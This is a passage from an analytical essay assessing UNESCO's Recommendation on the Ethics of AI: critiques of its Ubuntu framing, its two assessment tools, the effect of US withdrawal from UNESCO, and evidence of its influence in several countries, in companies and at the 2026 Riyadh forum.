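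Kinfe Yilma of the University of Leeds doubts that drawing more on Ubuntu would have made the Recommendation clearer. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, is sceptical that Ubuntu has clear principles, that people can apply them to AI, and that it represents the whole continent. The meaning of Ubuntu has changed over time and varies between communities. A developer who learns that "a person is a person through others" still does not know what to change in the design. Even Ubuntu's advocates accept that it is most prominent in southern Africa, and South Africa's current constitution does not mention it.

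Six of the 24 drafters came from Africa, but Yilma also argues that the Recommendation states that humans are interconnected without explaining what this means for AI. Unlike Ruttkamp-Bloem, Yilma treats the exclusion of Africans from AI debates as testimonial injustice.

Ruttkamp-Bloem expects people to follow rules more readily when the wording is familiar to them. Yilma's survey of AI strategies in Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda provides little support for this. Only Benin's strategy contains ideas close to Ubuntu, and it neither names the philosophy nor explains how to apply it. But the survey is weak evidence against her, because Mauritius and Egypt published their strategies before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, and the other three countries had only its diluted wording to draw on. Yilma's stronger point is that familiar words still need practical content. Yilma calls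 for people in Africa to define African AI ethics and specify how its principles apply.

### What the two assessment tools add

UNESCO responds to the objection of vagueness by keeping the principles general and supplying two tools for applying them. In its flyer, UNESCO presents the tools as a response to the impossibility of regulating every aspect of AI "without stifling innovation". In her slides, Ruttkamp-Bloem listed both tools first in the implementation strategy. Much of the work remains to be done. According to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026), UNESCO's deputy director-general said in September 2026 that its forum that week would explore how to turn ethical principles into practice.

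Under UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), an independent consultant or research organisation normally carries out the assessment with a national team from government, universities, civil society and business. They collect statistics and answer questions about five areas: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. For example, they find out whether the country has a data protection law, how many people have internet access, and whether universities teach AI ethics. The result is a country report with recommendations.

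The assessment can make a general policy provision much more specific. A ministry advised to develop a data governance strategy may not know where to begin. After the assessment, it might know that it has a privacy law but no agency with enough staff to enforce it. However, the methodology gives engineers little help and does not examine individual products in detail.

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who buy AI for public bodies, though developers can use it too. The project team first describes the system and its purpose, explains why the task needs AI, and sets out who is responsible and whom it will consult. It then works through questions based on the Recommendation's principles and identifies possible benefits and harms, the people affected, and ways to reduce the risks. This produces a written assessment that the team can update and publish.

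The "appropriate measures" clause depends on this tool, because it places monitoring within an ethical impact assessment. Suppose a city wants to buy software that flags welfare claims for fraud checks. The assessment would take its officials through roughly these steps:

1. They state what the software should achieve and consider whether a simpler method, such as random checks, would do.
2. They decide who will run the project and consult claimants and caseworkers.
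3. They examine the data for bias against particular neighbourhoods, and settle how a caseworker can overrule the software and how a claimant can appeal.
4. They consider what happens to people whom the software wrongly flags, how likely this is, and how to prevent it.
5. They write down their safeguards, which might include a monthly review of wrongly flagged claims by a named official.

By the end, "appropriate measures" has a definite meaning for this software. The city can also write the safeguards into its contract, which would make them binding on the supplier. But the officials still choose the standard, so another city could answer the same questions and settle for a yearly review, or set no error rate at which it would switch the software off. The tool makes it much clearer what to monitor and who should do it, but does much less to clarify how much monitoring is enough. It would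 not settle Kaushik's question about the courts either, since filling in a form cannot change what powers a data protection authority has over judges.

Self-assessment can also be superficial. A study by Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman, summarised in the Montreal report, examined 39 AI ethics tools available by the end of 2020. Almost all were for internal use, with little participation by marginalised groups or the public. Ayling and Chapman warned of a "checklist mentality", in which organisations treat assessment as a formality. UNESCO's tool came later and does ask about consultation and public information, but a team under pressure to buy a system can still answer the questions too leniently. The tool is also a questionnaire, so developers must look elsewhere for design specifications or test methods.

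GPD welcomed the planned Ethical Impact Assessment, partly because UNESCO promised to ground it in human rights law, but feared that it might distract from assessments based purely on human rights. A human rights assessment starts from rights that states have already accepted and identifies which of them a system could violate and what remedy the victims would have. An assessment built around ethical principles covers more ground, including environmental damage, but it could make a rights violation look like one concern to weigh among many. Ruttkamp-Bloem sees AI ethics as an early warning of human rights breaches, and told the Munich institute that it is "not a threat to human rights".

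In Europe, the tool has not displaced human rights assessments. The Council of Europe has since developed its own method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the EU AI Act will require some organisations to assess effects on fundamental rights before they use high-risk systems. The risk of displacement is greater where no law requires a separate human rights assessment and a ministry has only enough staff to complete one assessment.

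## The absence of the United States and the Recommendation's influence since 2021

The United States had no vote when UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation, and it is due to leave the organisation again on 31 December 2026. Critics see the country's absence as a serious weakness because many of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American.

### US membership since 2011

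The United States' dispute with UNESCO began before the Recommendation and has little to do with AI. When UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member in 2011, US law required the government to stop paying its contributions, and the United States later lost its vote because of the arrears.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | UNESCO admits Palestine; the United States stops paying |
| 2013 | The United States loses its vote in the General Conference |
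| October 2017 | The first Trump administration gives notice of withdrawal |
| 31 December 2018 | The United States leaves |
| November 2019 | UNESCO commissions the Recommendation |
| April and June 2021 | The United States attends the negotiations as an observer |
| November 2021 | The 193 member states adopt the Recommendation |
| July 2023 | The United States rejoins under President Biden |
| 22 July 2025 | The second Trump administration gives notice of withdrawal |
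| 31 December 2026 | The withdrawal is due to take effect |

News reports date the earlier US exit differently because UNESCO's Constitution delays every withdrawal until the end of the year after the notice. Akers (2025), in *Trump pulls US out of ‘woke’ Unesco*, gives 2017, when the government gave notice, while Particle.news' *United States Announces Third UNESCO Withdrawal With Departure Slated for December 2026* gives 2018, when the exit took effect. Under the same rule, the U.S. State Department (2025) announced that the country would remain a full member until the end of 2026, so it is still a member in early December 2026. There was no sign of a reversal in late September, when 凤凰网's *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), a Chinese news report, still listed UNESCO among the bodies Washington had said it would leave.

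The State Department said in 2025 that the United States was leaving UNESCO because of Palestine's membership, the agency's "divisive social and cultural causes" and its focus on the UN's development goals. Cottiero and Haggard (2025) point out in *Here We Go Again* that Democratic administrations had also opposed admitting Palestine. The United States gave notice of its earlier withdrawal in 2017, two years before UNESCO commissioned the Recommendation, and neither withdrawal was a judgment on it. AI did play a part in the US return, as US officials said in 2023 that China was filling the gap the United States had left at UNESCO, including in setting standards for AI.

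### What a vote would have changed

American officials could follow the 2021 negotiations and probably could have spoken in them, since UNESCO's record shows that another observer, an association of university teachers, spoke about a paragraph on education. But observers could not approve or block wording. The United States could have done both as a member, although that might not have made the text stronger. Delegates worked by consensus and had already softened much of the experts' draft, and a government protective of its technology companies could have asked them to soften it further.

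Membership would not have bound any American company. It would have required the US government, like other members, to report on what it had done, and caused it some embarrassment if it had done nothing. The United States has now been a member for more than three years, since July 2023, which provides a rough test of this. In that time, the Recommendation has created no more legal duties for OpenAI or Google than it did before.

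China is a useful comparison because it belonged to UNESCO throughout and joined in adopting the text. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%. Patents are an imperfect measure of power in AI, however, and the same chapter notes that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. China voted for a text that rejects mass surveillance, but mass surveillance continues there. A US vote would probably have had a similarly small direct effect on American companies.

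The absence of the United States matters more for what happens after adoption, because its government is best placed to turn the Recommendation into law for American companies but was not among those that agreed to try. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* makes the related point that the country will lose its part in future discussions on education, culture and science when it leaves.

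Other governments can still apply the Recommendation to American products in their own markets. Iran wanted a paragraph on the private sector to single out companies "with extra-territorial impacts". Most delegates refused, because this would have left out companies that operate only at home, but they accepted similar words in the passage on transparency. A government can therefore cite a provision written partly with foreign systems in mind when it wants to know how an imported system reaches its decisions.

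How much this helps depends on the size of the market. The EU can set terms for American companies because they want its customers. A small, poor country has much less leverage, and Okolo and Raji describe such countries as dependent on systems that foreign companies designed for other conditions. If a ministry there asks an American supplier for details of its training data and the supplier refuses, the ministry can look for another supplier, but that one may well also be American, or Chinese.

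### Ruttkamp-Bloem on concentrated power and unprotected places

Ruttkamp-Bloem has made no known public reply to the criticism about US membership. She does not mention it in her Rathenau interview or her 2023 slides, both from years when the United States was outside UNESCO, or in her later interview with TUM IEAI. Some of her general remarks are still relevant to the criticism.

She told the Munich institute that the AI business model supports the "current geopolitical power play". She also said that the whole world needs to take part in the conversation about governing AI, because today's decisions will shape the world future generations live in. People who talk of leaving no one behind usually mean the poor of the Global South, she said, but AI puts everyone at risk. This is partly why she worries about even one unprotected place. Such a gap could spread harm through the "ethics dumping"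 mentioned in her slides. For example, a company could test an emotion-recognition system on factory workers in a country with no privacy law, then sell the finished product everywhere else.

Ruttkamp-Bloem's argument about unprotected places, if it is right, strengthens the critics' case, although she does not draw this conclusion herself. The United States has laws that apply to AI, so it is not unprotected in the way that a country with no privacy law is. But global norms that leave out the country where so many AI developers are based have a large gap, and by her reasoning a gap in one country affects people everywhere.

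Ruttkamp-Bloem worries most about Africa's absence, and UNESCO has a better record of including African countries than its rivals. Okolo and Raji complain that the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are gaining momentum without most of the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The United States endorsed the OECD principles in 2019 but did not vote on UNESCO's Recommendation, while African governments did. Critics who fault UNESCO for the lack of an American vote should also fault the OECD for the absence of African governments.

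### How many countries take part

UNESCO's most quoted figure for the Recommendation's influence is the number of countries using its Readiness Assessment Methodology, which UNESCO (2025) put at over 70 in a submission to a UN commission on science and technology. The website of a Latin American AI index, indicelatam.cl, had earlier reported about 50, including 14 in Latin America. The count includes countries where the assessment is still under way, and UNESCO does not specify in the submission how many have finished.

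Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on the Recommendation, used the same figure to make a much stronger claim. In Mail & Guardian's *From code to cooperation* (2025), she wrote that the text was "already guiding national strategies in more than 70 countries". Starting an assessment does not show that a country has a strategy, or that the Recommendation guides it. Ramos was running for director-general at the time and said so in the article. She also wrote that all 194 member states had adopted the text, but there were only 193 in 2021. The United States became the 194th when it rejoined.

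Taking part is also cheap for many governments because others pay for the assessments. According to UNESCO's submission, the Patrick McGovern Foundation has funded assessments in 15 countries, Japan has funded them in 24, and a European Commission project covers 18. The foundation is American, so American money has helped spread the Recommendation even though the American government did not vote for it. A government that accepts a free assessment has shown some interest in AI policy, but not necessarily any willingness to restrict its own use of AI.

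The assessments produce useful facts. UNESCO reports that only 17% of people in rural Kenya have internet access, compared with 44% in cities, and that Indonesia spends 0.2% of its national income on research and development. In Senegal, farming tools trained on data from French-speaking cities did not work well in the countryside or in local languages. UNESCO chose these examples for a submission about science and innovation, which may explain why they mostly concern a country's capacity to use AI rather than abuses of it.

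A country can also score well on readiness despite a poor record on rights. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that data protection and cybersecurity laws have made El Salvador a regional leader on readiness indicators. In 2022 its government declared a state of emergency that suspended several rights of people under arrest. A readiness assessment is not meant to judge such measures, but a government can still use a favourable assessment to improve its image.

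The reports that states must submit to UNESCO would be better evidence, but no figure is readily available for how many governments replied in the first round. Even if many did, their reports would need checking against independent evidence, because each government describes its own conduct.

### From assessment to policy in three countries

The Netherlands was the first European country to complete the assessment. Two ministries commissioned it from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025) describes how the researchers collected data on about a hundred indicators and held two expert workshops in 2024. Their report praised Dutch legislation and the national algorithm register, a public list of algorithms that government bodies use. Other countries have since asked the Dutch team how to run their own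 assessments.

Most of what the report praised has other origins. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the government from using SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In January 2021 the government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Algorithms had therefore been a political issue for years when the national register opened in December 2022. TNO Vector also says that the Dutch government closely follows the EU's AI rules and the Council of Europe's convention. The EU's rules would bind the government even without UNESCO's work on AI. TNO Vector cites the country's above-average scores in UN e-government indexes and in rankings of AI research investment and cybersecurity,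 but these do not measure whether Dutch officials use AI ethically. It names no law or policy that the government changed because of the assessment, which probably did little more than give officials a useful overview.

The Recommendation had more room to make a difference in South Africa, Ruttkamp-Bloem's own country, where EU law does not apply. Ramos called the country one of the first to implement it. UNESCO's assessment found that 15% of South Africans had basic computer skills, against a global average of roughly 44%, and listed job losses from automation as a pressing concern. But South Africa is not among the 13 African countries that Okolo and Raji list as having introduced AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. Leaving it out may be slightly harsh, since the government had published a framework for a future AI policy in 2024. Even so, implementing the Recommendation at that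 point mainly meant carrying out the assessment. It is also hard to credit UNESCO with the framework, given earlier domestic work. A presidential commission on new technologies had proposed a national AI institute in 2020, and the data protection law that Johannesburg residents could use against the camera operators dates from 2013.

Chile is UNESCO's best evidence of the Recommendation's influence. It was the first country to finish the assessment, in less than a year, with a Chilean consultancy that UNESCO hired. According to UNESCO's submission, the assessment found poor coordination between ministries over data and no policies on AI and the environment. In May 2024 the government published an updated AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI. The timing is consistent with the assessment having influenced both, but UNESCO's *Chile*, the country report, credits the government with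 the initiative to update its strategy and thanks it for inviting UNESCO to assist. Chile would therefore probably have had a new policy anyway, though UNESCO may have affected its contents. The bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, an approach that draws more on the EU AI Act than on the Recommendation.

The Recommendation's influence is also hard to isolate elsewhere. Okolo and Raji describe how EU rules on data and AI have spread to other regions, so a new AI law in Africa or Latin America may follow the EU rather than UNESCO. In Cambodia, the competing influence came from inside the UN. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found that the country had no finalised AI strategy, and the United Nations University (UNU) says its AI network was also contributing to one. The network says it follows the Recommendation's principles, so UNESCO may deserve some indirect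 credit.

### What companies have done

There is much less evidence of change inside companies. In February 2024 eight organisations, including the American companies Microsoft, Salesforce and Mastercard, signed an agreement with UNESCO to apply the Recommendation's principles when they design and use AI. These three companies could commit to the text regardless of what their government did. But OpenAI, Google and Meta did not sign, and the agreement has no penalties.

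To show that such a promise had an effect, a company would have to identify a product it redesigned, delayed or cancelled because of the Recommendation. Even then, it would be hard to separate UNESCO's influence from that of customers, lawyers and the EU. There is little public evidence that the Recommendation has changed companies' practices more than the guidelines Ruttkamp-Bloem criticised in 2020 did.

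### The Riyadh forum

UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI took place in Riyadh in September 2026. Ajel News' *UNESCO AI ethics forum to be held in Riyadh* reported beforehand that the forum would review member states' progress in implementing the Recommendation. About 1,200 people took part in more than 30 sessions, according to Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026), an Arabic report from the opening.

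The forum's main known product is a joint statement by Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, an AI ethics centre in Riyadh whose board is chaired by the head of the Saudi data and AI authority. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) reports that it followed a closed meeting of more than 60 ministers and international representatives. The statement is a call for cooperation from the organisers, so it commits the visiting governments to very little.

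At the opening, that Saudi official, Abdullah Alghamdi, described his country's progress, citing a 2021 data protection law, AI ethics principles from 2022 that he said were in line with the Recommendation, and a new national framework for managing AI risks. The law cannot be a result of the adopted text, because the king approved it two months before the adoption. The ethics principles came afterwards, but they are also voluntary guidance, so the Recommendation led at most to another voluntary text. Xinhua also reported Alghamdi's view that countries should start from common principles and adapt their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts. This is close to Ruttkamp-Bloem's position, except that she sets international law as the limit.

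UNESCO's director-general, Khaled el-Enany, told the news agency AFP that the organisation was "uniquely positioned" to moderate the global debate on AI's risks (Arab News, *UNESCO can be 'moderator' in AI debate*, 2026). Unless the United States reverses its decision to leave before the end of December, UNESCO will have to do so without the country as a member.
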